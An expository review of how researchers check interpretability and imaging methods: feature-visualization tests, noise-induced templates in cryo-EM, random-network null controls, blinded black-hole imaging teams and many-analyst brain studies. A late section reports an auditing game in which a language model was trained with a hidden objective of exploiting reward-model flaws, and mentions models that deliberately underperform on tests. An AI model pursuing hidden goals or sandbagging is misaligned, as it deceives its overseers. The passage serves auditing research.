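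A picture could still excite the right unit for the wrong reasons, so Geirhos and colleagues looked at the activations in all the layers leading to that unit. They studied output units of Inception-V1 because it is known what these should detect. The "cat" output, for example, should respond to cats. A good picture of what this unit detects should contain things like paws and fur, so it should activate many of the same earlier units as photographs of cats.

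To compare two images at a given layer, they listed all the layer's activations for each image and computed Spearman's rank correlation. This is 1 if the two images put the activations in the same order from weakest to strongest, and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The raw correlation is hard to interpret, because any two photographs have something in common and two photographs of cats are far from identical. So they averaged it over three kinds of pair. Let $r_{\text{same}}$ be the average for two photographs of the same class, $r_{\text{diff}}$ the average for two photographs of different classes, and $r_{\text{vis}}$ the average for a visualization and a photograph of its class. The scaled score is

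$$s = \frac{r_{\text{vis}} - r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{diff}}}$$

If the three averages at some layer were 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, the score would be 0.1 divided by 0.4, or 0.25. A score of 1 means the visualization is as similar to photographs of cats as they are to each other. A score of 0 means it is no more similar to them than a photograph of an airplane or a pizza.

Comparing every pair of photographs would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so Geirhos and colleagues took ten random classes, made ten visualizations of each, and compared only a sample of the pairs. The similarity score stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same result.

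Geirhos and colleagues tested whether visualizations score badly simply because they look strange. They used photographs from two other collections, one with the same classes as ImageNet but harder for classifiers, and one containing only objects outside those classes. In both, photographs of the same class were much more similar to each other than visualizations were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. Ordinary unfamiliarity is therefore not enough to explain the low scores, though the researchers acknowledge that the visualizations could be much stranger than either collection.

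They conclude that feature visualizations do not explain how networks process natural images. The evidence is strongest in the middle of the network. In the earliest layers, which respond to edges and colours at particular positions, two photographs of cats may have little more in common than a cat and an airplane. This makes the score's denominator small, so a low score is weaker evidence. They left out layers where the denominator was below 0.01. They also accept that a good visualization may differ from photographs in low-level detail. But the near-zero scores continue into layers that Olah and his coauthors describe as responding to parts of objects, where a picture of a cat ought to resemble other pictures of cats.

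Passing the test would not prove that a picture shows what a unit responds to. A realistic picture of a cow on grass could pass even if the unit responds only to the grass. Photographs pass automatically, whether or not they show what causes the response. VITAL would probably score well, but that would be weak evidence in its favour, because the method already optimizes for something close to what the test measures.

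### What the position of a peak leaves open

Geirhos and colleagues also asked when a feature visualization is guaranteed to be informative. They treated a unit as a function $f$ that takes an image $x$ and returns an activation between 0 and 1. A perfect visualization would provide the images with the highest and lowest activations, $x_{\max}$ and $x_{\min}$, along with those activations, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$. They then asked how well someone could use these to predict $f(x)$ for another image.

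One crude strategy is always to guess the midpoint, $(f_{\max}+f_{\min})/2$, which can never be wrong by more than half the range. Their first theorem establishes that no strategy can guarantee anything better. Write $D$ for the predictions that someone makes from the visualization. For any strategy and any unit $f$, there is another function $f'$ with exactly the same visualization for which

$$\max_x\,|f'(x) - D(x)| \;\ge\; \frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}$$

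This holds for arbitrary functions and for neural networks, even if the person knows that $f$ is monotonic, meaning that brightening a pixel can only push the activation one way.

Two units can share a correct feature visualization and still respond differently to other images. For an image with a single pixel, one unit might stay at 0 until the pixel's brightness reaches 0.5 and then climb steadily to 1. Another might climb steadily from 0 to 1 as the brightness rises to 0.5, then stay at 1. Both are lowest for a black pixel and highest for a white one, so the same visualization is correct for both. But at a brightness of 0.5 the first unit gives 0 and the second gives 1, so any single prediction from that visualization is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them.

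Convex functions, whose graphs never bend downwards, are more constrained, so the unavoidable error falls to a quarter of the range. For example, $f(x) = x$ and the first unit above are both convex and have the same visualization. At a brightness of 0.5, $f$ gives 0.5 and the first unit gives 0. At 0.7, they give 0.7 and 0.4, so we can't even tell from the visualization whether the activation is nearer its highest or its lowest value.

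Guarantees exist for very simple functions, such as a straight line in one variable. A function that is linear in many pixels can still be ambiguous, because the limits on brightness push the image that maximizes it into a corner of the allowed range, and functions with quite different slopes can peak at the same corner. Geirhos and colleagues note that a regularizer could remove this ambiguity, as the known penalty did for the linear unit in the previous section.

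The theorems show that no way of reading feature visualizations is guaranteed to be correct, but they don't show that visualizations usually mislead. For every unit that a person reads correctly, the same reading would be wrong for some other function, though training may seldom produce that function. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are simple enough for a network to learn. They leave open how often this happens, since answering that would require a much better theory of what training produces. They also see no conflict with the experiment in which people chose correctly 82 percent of the time, because a person's way of reading the pictures may happen to suit the units tested. That experiment suggests that it often does for photographs at the extremes of a unit's activation. The near-chance scores in the harder version suggest that it stops working once the photographs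 are somewhat less extreme.

The theorems also cannot explain why photographs did better than synthetic pictures. According to Geirhos and colleagues, the same argument applies to the photographs that activate a unit most strongly, since these also show only the function near its maximum. The advantage has to come from something about trained networks or about people, and they suggest that one possible cause is the difference in processing that their layer-by-layer test found.

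They tried once to connect the theory with typical units. If simple functions are easier to understand from their peaks, people should do better on units that behave more linearly. For 84 units of Inception-V1, they measured how much the gradient changed direction during the search. Units whose gradient turned less in the first steps were somewhat easier for people (correlation −0.36). But a second measure of linearity, based on the whole search path, was unrelated to how well people did, and they regard the evidence as preliminary.

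### Altered networks and practical advice

Geirhos and colleagues also demonstrated that someone with access to a network can alter it to produce misleading feature visualizations while barely changing how it processes ordinary photographs. Astronomers and doctors don't face this problem, because nobody alters a galaxy or a tumour to mislead the people imaging it. Their checks guard against noise, missing data and the imager's own assumptions. An auditor who receives a network from a company also has to consider whether someone altered it for the audit, and Geirhos and colleagues advise against relying on feature visualizations in that situation.

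For other uses, they recommend feature visualizations for exploring a network, not for confirming a claim about it. A researcher who suspects from a picture that a unit detects dog faces, for example, should then test the idea another way. They ask anyone who proposes a new visualization method to run the layer-by-layer comparison on it. They also advise always combining the pictures with other methods, including photographs from the dataset, but warn that a network's owner can also manipulate which photographs activate a unit most.

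The human experiments only partly support the advice about photographs. In the covered-patch task, people who saw five photographs and four synthetic pictures did no better than people who saw nine photographs. The mixture may be more useful as a warning, because a researcher who sees both can notice when they suggest different interpretations.

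## Running a method on pure noise and on untrained networks

The tests of feature visualization against photographs all used trained networks, where a picture may be partly right. To remove that ambiguity, a researcher can run a null control, applying the full method to an input or network that contains none of what the method looks for. Anything the method finds must then come from another source. The best-known example in electron microscopy involves a portrait of Albert Einstein.

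### Einstein from noise

Microscopists use cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM) to work out the shapes of proteins and other large molecules from pictures of frozen samples. Electrons damage the molecules, so microscopists keep the electron dose low, which leaves each picture mostly noise. They also don't know which way each molecule faced or exactly where it lay. To get a clear image, they align thousands of pictures and average them, often using a template, a guess at what the molecule looks like.

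If cryo-EM pictures contain only noise, their plain average fades to a blank as the number of pictures grows. But if software first shifts each picture to the position where it best matches a template, the average comes to look like the template. *Blob-ology and biology of cryo-EM*, an interview with the microscopist Helen Saibil, reproduces a 2009 demonstration by Shatsky and colleagues in which a photograph of Einstein emerges from 1,000 images of white noise.

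The effect has an exact answer when only two alignments are possible. Let the template $x$ be a list of $d$ pixel values whose squares add up to 1, and let each noise image $n_i$ be a list of $d$ independent values from a standard normal distribution. The software may leave a noise image alone or flip its sign, which turns it into its photographic negative, and it chooses whichever matches the template better. The match is $g_i = n_i \cdot x$, the sum of the pixel-by-pixel products, and it too follows a standard normal distribution. After the flip the match is $|g_i|$, which is never negative and has the average value

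$$\mathbb{E}|g| = 2\int_0^\infty g\,\frac{e^{-g^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dg = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \approx 0.80$$

The rest of the noise image, at right angles to the template, is independent of $g_i$. The flip therefore reverses it half the time for no reason connected with its content, and it averages to zero. What remains is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \operatorname{sign}(n_i \cdot x)\, n_i \;\longrightarrow\; \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\; x$$

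So the average of $M$ noise images tends to 0.80 of the template. Adding more images doesn't remove the template and only reduces the leftover noise, whose overall size is about $\sqrt{d/M}$ for images of $d$ pixels. With 10,000 pixels, the correlation between the average and the template is 0.08 after 100 noise images, 0.62 after 10,000 and 0.99 after a million. The picture sharpens as data accumulate, which would ordinarily count as evidence that something is there, even though the images contain only noise.

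Real software chooses among many alignments. In *Einstein from Noise*, Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory (2026) analyse the case of shifts by describing each image as a sum of striped patterns, as MACO does for feature visualizations. They prove that the phases, or stripe positions, of the average converge to those of the template, and that the squared error falls in proportion to $1/M$. The strengths of the stripes need not match, so the average resembles the template without copying it. When the images are very large and a few patterns do not dominate the template, the strengths also match, up to a common factor of $\sigma\sqrt{2\log d}$, where $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise and $d$ is now also the number of possible shifts. With $\sigma = 1$ and 10,000 shifts, the formula gives about 4.3, compared with 0.80 for two alignments, because the software picks the best match from more candidates.

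Those proofs mainly cover Gaussian noise. For other kinds of noise, the phases do not always converge, but Balanov and colleagues show that the average is still positively correlated with the template for a very broad class of noise.

*Statistical Analysis of the Structure from Noise Phenomenon in Generalized Procrustes Problems* (Yin and Ling, 2026) extends the analysis to rotations and to observations that lose a dimension, as a flat picture of a molecule does. It uses clouds of labelled points instead of images. When pure noise is aligned to a template and averaged, the expected result keeps the template's principal directions but may be stretched by a different amount along each. Setting every dimension in the paper's formula to one gives the $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ of the two-alignment case. In the paper's simulations, a Mickey Mouse head made of 4,000 points becomes visible after about 10,000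 observations of noise.

The paper also considers data that contain a faint real object. Under a condition on the template that the two-alignment case satisfies, the expected average differs from the pure-noise result only by an amount proportional to the square of the signal's strength. Suppose that each noise image also contains a real object of unit length, at strength 0.1 and with a random sign, and that the object's correlation with the template is 0.5. The template still contributes 0.80 to the average, while the part of the object that the template lacks contributes only 0.0035. A signal ten times stronger raises the object's contribution to 0.33. If the object is uncorrelated with the template, it does not appear in the average at any strength. The effect can therefore occur even when a microscopist knows that the sample contains real molecules.

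Some alignment methods are less prone to Einstein from noise. *Bayesian Perspective for Orientation Determination in Cryo-EM* compares taking the single most likely orientation of each molecule with averaging over the possible orientations, and reports that the effect is weaker with averaging. In the example with two signs, a researcher who expects the template at strength 0.1 would give both signs almost equal weight, and the average of pure noise would tend to about 0.1 of the template. That is much less than 0.80, but it is also almost exactly the faint signal the researcher expected to find.

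### Picking particles by template

Before aligning images of molecules, microscopists have to find the molecules in a larger image called a micrograph. One method slides a template across the micrograph and keeps each patch whose match exceeds a threshold. Averaging the kept patches can also produce the template from pure noise, even without shifting or flipping them, because the method selects patches that happen to resemble the template. If a patch of standard normal noise has to reach a match of 3.8 with a single template, about one patch in 14,000 qualifies, and the average of the qualifying patches is about 4.0 times the template.

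In *Structure from Noise*, Balanov, Zabatani and Bendory (2026) made 1,000 micrographs of pure noise and used standard software to pick 200,000 patches from them, with 20 views of a known molecule as templates. RELION, a widely used program, then sorted the patches into groups from a random start, with no template. The group averages still closely resembled the 20 views, so leaving the template out of later steps does not remove the bias it introduced when the patches were picked.

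In another experiment, the researchers put 200 images of a real enzyme into each artificial micrograph and picked patches by matching them to templates of an unrelated structure, a ribosome. The three-dimensional result was a hybrid of the enzyme and the ribosome. Its correlation with the true enzyme was 0.59, compared with 0.69 when the templates came from the enzyme. The researchers chose the ribosome to make the error easy to see, and they warn that a wrong template that resembles the true structure could be harder to notice.

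A neural network that picks particles has no explicit template, but its training can have a similar effect. When Balanov and colleagues ran the network Topaz on pure noise, the average of the patches it chose contained a faint central disc, while randomly chosen patches averaged to almost nothing. They had lowered Topaz's acceptance threshold from the usual probability of 0.5 to 0.25, which they say users often do with difficult data. Topaz was less biased than template matching, but both produced false structure that recurred across separate sets of noise.

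These effects were central to a dispute over images of an HIV protein. In May 2013, Youdong Mao and colleagues published a model in the journal PNAS of the protein spike that HIV uses to attach to human cells. The model had a cavity at the spike's centre. Critics asked whether the images contained the protein at all. According to Yin and Ling, Henderson explained how picking by template can turn noise into an apparently meaningful map. Van Heel demonstrated this with micrographs of random noise. The dispute continued in four more PNAS papers.

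By late October, according to The Scientist, three papers from other groups had reported similar structures that were inconsistent with the cavity. Physics Today's *Structure of important HIV protein disputed* (2013) was more cautious, because the proteins are so small and unstable that they are hard to image. The later structures are good evidence against the cavity, but they don't show what the original images contained, since a model can be wrong even when the data are real.

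In *High-resolution noise substitution to measure overfitting and validate resolution*, Chen, McMullan and colleagues (2013) replace the finest detail in real microscope images with noise and repeat the same processing. Any fine detail in the new map must then come from the processing. They also report that colleagues in the field had been reluctant to use the two main safeguards against such errors because these gave lower estimates of resolution.

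*Validation of 3D EM Reconstructions* (Heymann, 2015) proposes using the phantom template that appears in averaged noise as a baseline. Enough noise images will reproduce any map, so the useful comparison is between equal numbers of real and noise images. In the two-alignment example, 10,000 noise images already give a correlation of 0.62 with the template. If an average of 10,000 real images correlated no better, it would be no evidence for the template.

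### From a dead salmon to a network with random weights

In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues ran a null control for brain imaging by placing a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showing it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time showed apparent responses to the emotions in the pictures in parts of the salmon's brain, because it tested each small volume of the brain separately without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5 percent threshold, 10,000 uncorrected tests on pure noise give about 500 false positives.

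*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses "dead salmon" for any case where a full analysis of a system with no relevant mechanism still returns an explanation. Such systems are easy to make from neural networks, because a network's weights start out random.

Julius Adebayo and colleagues made this kind of test well known in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They took a trained image classifier, replaced its weights with random ones layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputed the heat map at each stage. A map of how the network reached its answer should change once the network can no longer produce that answer. Plain gradient maps did change, but maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that passes only positive signals back through the network, stayed much the same and still outlined the objects in the photograph.

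A heat map can look sensible without depending on what the network learned. One common method multiplies the gradient at each pixel by the pixel's brightness. For a white bird on a black, zero-valued background, this map is blank everywhere except on the bird, whatever the network's weights are. A reader might conclude that the network was relying on the bird.

Later work questioned how much the test can establish. Yona and Greenfeld argued in 2021 that some of the results reflect the tasks Adebayo and colleagues chose rather than the saliency methods. If the object is the only thing in a picture, correct maps for a trained and a random network could well look alike. In 2023 Binder and colleagues pointed out that randomizing the upper layers leaves the strong activations below them in place. Those activations tend to keep contributing strongly to the output, so even an accurate map should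 change only partly. They also showed that uninformative maps can score very well on the test. The test is still good evidence against a method whose maps ignore the weights, but it is a poor way to rank the methods that pass.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues applied the test to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They trained SAEs on transformers, the type of network behind language models, with random weights instead of learned ones. They scored the features automatically, by having a language model label each one and measuring how well the label predicted where the feature was active. Across several sizes of the Pythia language models, features from random transformers often scored about as well as features from trained ones.

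A random transformer suits an SAE well. It gives each word or word fragment its own random list of numbers, and two random lists of 512 numbers are almost at right angles, with a typical cosine of about 0.04. The layers above scramble these lists but keep much of what distinguishes them. An SAE can therefore assign a feature to a common word, and a label such as "the word *river*" will predict the feature's activity well. The label is correct, but it describes the input text rather than anything the network learned.

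SAEs can still be defended, because the features of trained networks may be more abstract than those of random ones. They may, for example, respond to a topic across many different words, and an average label score would not show this difference. Heap and colleagues recommend measuring abstractness directly and making routine comparisons with random networks. Their result is strong evidence against treating high label scores as proof that an SAE has found what a network learned, but much weaker evidence that SAEs fail to find it.

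Other methods have the same weakness. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites searches for circuits in small networks that returned explanations even when the networks were random. It also cites a proof by Sutter and colleagues that existing methods for matching a network to a proposed algorithm can, in general, succeed on random networks. Those methods intervene on the network and observe the effect, so methods that use interventions can still produce false findings.

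### Testing against a hundred random networks

The paper's minimal example runs 300 sentences from film reviews through BERT, an older language model, with its weights set at random. It averages the activations over each sentence and tests whether the main directions of variation in each layer correlate with whether the review is positive. Several correlations pass the 5 percent significance threshold. A probe, which is a small classifier trained to read a property from activations, also does better than guessing.

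Correcting for the number of tests should remove the correlations, as it did with the salmon. The probe's success is harder to dismiss because the probe does much better than guessing. Only a comparison with other random networks can show whether its accuracy is high enough to suggest that a network has learned something.

The paper turns this comparison into a formal test. The researcher computes a score $T$ for the trained network, such as the accuracy of a probe, then repeats the whole analysis on $B$ randomized networks to get scores $T_1, \dots, T_B$. The p-value is

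$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B+1}$$

where the numerator counts the random networks that do at least as well. The added ones keep the rate of false alarms at or below the chosen threshold for any $B$. If the trained network beats all of 20 random ones, $\hat p$ is 1/21, or 0.048.

In a comparison with 100 random networks, the results depended heavily on what the probe had to find. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing by a wide margin in every layer of trained BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random versions in any layer. Even a random network represents "awful" and "wonderful" differently, and averaging over the sentence works somewhat like counting how often each word appears. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, and its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers. For parts of speech, only the middle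 layers beat the random networks.

The third experiment tested whether probes on Pythia-160m, a small language model, could predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The randomized versions of the model kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words at the network's input. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45 percent of the variation in location. This fell to about 38 percent after the randomized layers and rose slightly after the trained ones. By the final layers, the difference between the two was far larger than chance would produce. The trained network therefore adds geographical structure, but much of what a probe finds there is already present in the embeddings.

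### What each null control can rule out

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several alternatives to randomizing every weight. Each keeps a different part of the trained system and so tests a different rival explanation.

| Control | What it keeps | What it can rule out as the whole explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Randomize all weights | Architecture, inputs and method | Anything that exists before training |
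| Randomize the layers but keep the embeddings | Trained word representations | Information already in the embeddings |
| Randomize one block of layers | The rest of the trained network | Structure that does not depend on what that block learned |
| Rotate the activations at random | Distances and angles between activations | The overall geometry, as opposed to particular units or directions |
| Shuffle the labels | The trained network and its activations | A probe's ability to fit arbitrary labels |
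| Use a partly trained checkpoint | Whatever the network had learned by then | Structure from earlier training |

The control has to suit the claim. Randomly rotating a network's activations is a useful control for the claim that one unit stands for one concept, because rotation mixes the units together. It is uninformative for a linear probe, which works equally well after the rotation because its weights can be rotated to match. For a claimed circuit behind a skill, a useful control is a checkpoint saved just before the network acquires that skill. If the method finds an equally convincing circuit there, the researcher has reason to doubt the claim, although part of the mechanism might have formed before the skill appeared.

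An untrained network is a more demanding control than noise is in microscopy. A noise image contains no structure, so any face in the average comes from the template and the alignment. An untrained network given real photographs or text still has structured inputs, and its architecture preserves some of that structure. Convolutional layers keep neighbouring pixels together, and transformers have connections that carry each word's representation past the layers unchanged. A probe that finds parts of speech in a random network is therefore detecting real structure, but that structure does not come from training. For this reason, the paper focuses on how much the trained network improves on the random one. A random network with random inputs would be closer to the microscopists' control.

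The same reasoning applies to feature visualization. If the prior is a learned image generator, even the picture for a unit with random weights would look like a photograph. Researchers could make such pictures for many random units and run the experiment in which people use the pictures to predict which photograph excites a unit. If people did well on random units as well, their success on trained units would be weaker evidence that the pictures reveal something learned.

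### What a network gains by passing

Null controls are easier to build for networks than for microscopes. A microscopist has to imitate the noise of real ice and detectors, and may get it wrong, but a researcher can make an untrained network of exactly the right architecture with the code that made the original. Many of the controls need no retraining, and some take a single run of the network or less. SAEs are an exception because the researcher has to train a new one on every randomized network, so the test with 20 random networks would need 20 extra SAEs.

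A null control addresses only some of the ways an explanation can fail. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four kinds of failure. Estimation error covers variation between samples, settings and random starts, as well as missing statistical corrections like the one in the salmon study. Misspecification means even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network poorly. Non-identifiability means several incompatible explanations fit equally well. In the fourth, the researcher measures one thing and claims another, for instance by taking a probe's success as proof that the network computes the concept. The random-BERT example combines the fourth failure with estimation error.

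Comparisons with untrained networks are most useful for checking whether a measurement supports the claim based on it, and ordinary statistics addresses estimation error. Neither is enough to identify the correct explanation when several fit well. The paper presents this as the deeper problem and describes the removal of dead-salmon findings as "a low bar".

Failing a full-randomization test is therefore more informative than passing it. If a method gives equally good results on an untrained network, those results are not evidence about what training did. Passing shows only that the method's output depends on training. For example, a program could use a network's weights to seed a random-number generator and display the resulting static as a heat map. The map would change completely whenever the weights changed, but nobody could learn from it how the network works. The hybrid of enzyme and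 ribosome is a less artificial example. It differs from what pure noise would have given because the enzyme was in the data, but part of its structure came from the wrong template.

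## Independent teams and analysts who do not know the answer

A null control tests a method, but a person still has to choose the settings, decide which data to leave out and judge when a picture is finished. Someone who expects a particular result can make each of these choices honestly and still bias the picture towards that result. Imagers guard against this by withholding information from the analysts.

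### Four teams and one black hole

The EHT collaboration had good reason to worry about drift when it began to image M87. Its array had fewer sites than most, and nobody had made such an image at its wavelength or imaged a black hole in comparable detail. Theory predicted a bright ring around a dark centre, so everyone knew what a successful picture ought to look like. *First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. IV* describes how the collaboration split the people making the images into four teams and barred the teams from telling each other their results, or even which telescopes seemed to have poor data. Each team could otherwise prepare the data and make the image as it liked.

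Teams 1 and 2 used regularized maximum likelihood, which searches for the image with the best combined score on data fit and regularizers. Teams 3 and 4 mainly used CLEAN, a standard method in radio astronomy since the 1970s. CLEAN starts with the streaky image computed directly from the incomplete measurements. It repeatedly finds the brightest spot, records a point of light there and subtracts the pattern that the array would produce from such a point. Finally, it blurs the recorded points to a realistic resolution.

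The teams worked without contact for seven weeks, then submitted their images to a website for comparison. All four images show a ring about 40 microarcseconds across (a degree contains 3.6 billion microarcseconds) that is brighter in the south. The images differ substantially in the ring's thickness, its brightness and how the brightness varies around it. Some of these differences come from the teams' assumptions about how much of M87's light originates in the central region. Team 1's image contains 0.94 janskys, a unit of radio brightness, while the other three contain 0.42 or 0.43. The two teams that used CLEAN also applied a final blur 20 microarcseconds wide, which makes a ring look thicker, while the other two teams applied no final blur.

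The images also differed in how well they fit the data. The teams' misfits in one important quantity were similar on the early version of the data they had used, between 2.06 and 2.48, where about 1 is ideal. But on the later public version, with no allowance for systematic error, the misfit was 1.13 for Team 1 and 5.40 for Team 2. Both images contain the ring, so the ring doesn't seem to depend on fine details of the fit.

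The exercise is good evidence that the ring did not come from one team's judgment or from one of the two algorithms. It also gives reason to doubt the ring's thickness, which anyone who had seen only one of the images might have taken as a measurement. But all four teams knew the theory and used data from the same night with the same initial calibration. If the calibration had put a ring-like pattern into the data, they would probably all have reproduced it.

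The collaboration then ended the blinding and surveyed many imaging settings using test objects of known shape. This stage was not entirely independent of the blind one, because its CLEAN script searched for light only inside a disc, and the astronomers used the structure common to the early images as a guide for placing the disc.

### Imaging challenges

The EHT's imagers had practised on simulated data before the 2017 observations. Bouman (2017), in *Extreme Imaging via Physical Model Inversion*, describes the first four EHT Imaging Challenges, in which participants knew the properties of the telescope and its noise but not the true images. Bouman hid the images because people who test their own algorithm on data they generated themselves introduce some bias, even when they try hard to be fair. Bouman included ordinary photographs as well as images of black holes in a related public collection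 of test data, because an imaging algorithm must be able to reveal that a source does not look as expected.

Astronomers have since run similar challenges for a planned expansion of the array, though not always blind. *The ngEHT Analysis Challenges* (Roelofs, Blackburn and colleagues, 2022) describes the first, in which participants had the true images and the script that generated the data. Every reconstruction of M87 recovered the dark centre, but only some recovered the much fainter jet. The next challenge added realistic errors from weather and instruments. At the longest wavelength tested, every reconstruction of M87 with the existing array contained false structure. This became far less severe or disappeared when the simulation added ten stations.

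According to *Dynamic and polarimetric VLBI imaging with a multiscalar approach* (2023), the third challenge was blind, meaning that the organizers disclosed neither the true source nor the specific errors they had put into the data. The paper's method did worse on it than on simple test shapes, but its images were still consistent with the true motion of a bright spot. An open challenge can show what an algorithm is capable of, but a participant who has seen the answer may know when to stop adjusting, so a blind challenge is closer to the conditions of a real observation.

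The EHT collaboration used a blind test again for a study of polarization, the direction in which radio waves vibrate, which carries information about magnetic fields near the black hole. Akiyama, Albentosa-Ruíz and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon-scale variability of M87\*, from 2017–2021 EHT observations*, imaged data from 2017, 2018 and 2021 with seven methods. They first gave the imaging teams simulated data for each year's array, without revealing the true images or how the data had been generated. Every method recovered the ring's diameter to within 2 microarcseconds in every year. Polarization was harder to recover. The polarized images scored between 0.7 and 0.9 for the 2017 array and above 0.9 for the two later arrays, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the truth.

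Methods can agree and still be wrong. The researchers also measured the average fraction of the ring's light that is polarized, and six of the seven methods, all but Themis, tended to underestimate it. With real data and no known answer, a reader comparing the seven would naturally have treated Themis as the outlier.

The test also exposed an error in one of the regularizers of a method called MOEA/D, which the researchers found after they had revealed the true images. They fixed it, reran the method and published the new results, but did not count them as blind. This was right because the correction, though legitimate, was made after they had seen the answer. A more important limitation is that all the hidden images came from one simulation of gas around a black hole, which the researchers chose because it had already passed tests against EHT data. The test is therefore weaker evidence about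 how the methods would handle a source unlike the simulation.

### What each kind of blinding removes

Researchers use the word "blind" for several arrangements that guard against different biases. The M87 teams were blind to one another's work, which kept them from copying or adjusting an odd-looking result to match everyone else's. In the imaging challenges, participants were blind to a planted answer, so they could not tune a method until it gave the right picture, and the organizers could measure the errors. A third arrangement is pre-registration, in which researchers fix their predictions and analysis before they see the data. This prevents them from trying several analyses and then presenting the most successful one as the plan.

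An error that everyone shares survives all of these. Suppose that $k$ teams estimate the same quantity, that each team's error has variance $\sigma^2$, and that the errors of any two teams have correlation $\rho$ because the teams rely on the same data and assumptions. The variance of their average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

Adding teams shrinks only the second term. With $\rho = 0.8$, the average of four teams has a variance of $0.85\sigma^2$, and the average of seventy still has about $0.80\sigma^2$. Shared error also makes the teams look more reliable than they are, because it doesn't show up as disagreement. The expected variance between their results is only $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$, or $0.2\sigma^2$ here.

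A planted answer can expose an error shared by the methods, as it did with the polarized fraction, but only if the simulation contains whatever causes the error in real data. If the simulation and the imaging software share a false assumption about how a telescope behaves, the test will not reveal it. Pre-registration commits analysts to any mistaken assumption in their plan.

New measurements can remove an error specific to the old ones. The EHT observed M87 again in 2018 and in 2021 with additional stations, and Akiyama and colleagues report that the ring kept a diameter of about 44 microarcseconds. The ring is therefore unlikely to be an accident of the 2017 data, though it could still come from an assumption shared by all the imaging methods.

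### Seventy analyses of one set of brain scans

Parallel analysis is also informative when the teams disagree. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) gave 70 independent teams the same functional MRI data from 108 people who made decisions involving risk. Functional MRI uses blood flow to track brain activity. Each team answered nine yes-or-no questions about whether a certain brain region was significantly active in relation to a certain feature of the task (*Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*). Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues report that no two teams chose the same workflow.

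The teams largely agreed on four of the nine questions. About 84 percent answered yes to one, and about 6 percent answered yes to each of the other three. On each of the remaining five, between 21 and 37 percent answered yes. If each of those five has a single right answer, at least a fifth of the teams got it wrong.

The statistical maps behind these answers were often much more alike than the answers. Suppose a region counts as active if its score exceeds 3.1, and two teams calculate 3.0 and 3.2. Their results are almost the same, but one team reports no activity and the other reports a finding. Some of the disagreement therefore came from turning a continuous measurement into a yes or a no, and when the researchers combined the maps, they found regions on which the teams converged. This is a reason to compare the measurements as well as the conclusions. Combining maps also has limits.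 The later statistical paper, which used the maps of 55 of the teams, assumes that all the workflows are correct. That assumption is reasonable for studying how much results vary, but an analysis based on it can't identify an incorrect workflow.

The study also gives a sense of how much four teams can miss. If someone had picked four of the seventy at random, they would have agreed unanimously between 16 and 37 percent of the time on each of the five divided questions. An observer would then have seen no sign of the disagreement. (This is not a direct estimate for M87, where the ring was a much more conspicuous feature than activity close to a statistical threshold.)

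Kummerfeld and Jones (2023), in *One data set, many analysts*, point out that readers of a single published analysis often can't tell how the analysts made their choices or how those choices affected the findings. The usual margin of error doesn't help, because it covers only the uncertainty within one workflow and leaves out the uncertainty from choosing that workflow over others.

Disagreement of this kind also occurs outside functional MRI. *Reproducibility of findings in modern PET neuroimaging* describes a challenge using PET, a scan that follows a radioactive tracer through the body. The teams reached different results even on a simulated dataset, where they had fewer choices to make than in a real study. *Successful reproduction of a large EEG study across software packages* mentions two projects, inspired by the 70-team study, in which many teams will analyse the same recordings of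 the brain's electrical activity.

### A hidden objective in a language model

Interpretability researchers have held a contest much like a blind imaging challenge. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams, who did not know the objective, to investigate the model. A language model deliberately trained to have a behaviour like this is called a model organism. The objective was to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training, whether or not this helped the user. One flaw the language model had learned about was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate.

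Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a larger set of such models. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, and between them they used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to make the model reveal the objective. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers.

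This shows that people can find a planted objective without knowing what it is, which is harder and more realistic than confirming one they already know about. It is much weaker evidence of how often they would succeed. If the four teams were a random sample of auditors, a 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 19 to 99 percent.

The fourth team plausibly failed because it had less access, but it was the only team working under that restriction. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, there would still be a one-in-four chance that it would be this one. Sheshadri and colleagues mention another auditing game that also suggests access matters, in which prompts and answers alone were not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

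The game can't show how much the interpretability methods contributed either, because every team that could use a sparse autoencoder could also read the training data. To separate the effect of the methods from that of the data, the organizers would have needed several teams with only the weights and several with only the data. They would also have needed an unaltered model to test whether a team would report a hidden objective where none existed, because all four teams examined the same model, which had one.

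Adding these conditions would require new human auditors, because a person who has learned the answer can't take part again. Sheshadri and colleagues give this as one reason for replacing human auditors with AI agents, which can start every investigation without memory of the last.

### Predictions fixed before training

Pre-registration takes much less effort than assembling teams, and at least one interpretability study has used it. In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) studied small networks that learn to solve physics equations by adjusting their weights until their output satisfies the equation. They asked whether the activations also represent the equation's separate terms. The Burgers equation, for example, has an advection term that describes how a wave carries itself along and a diffusion term that describes how it smooths out.

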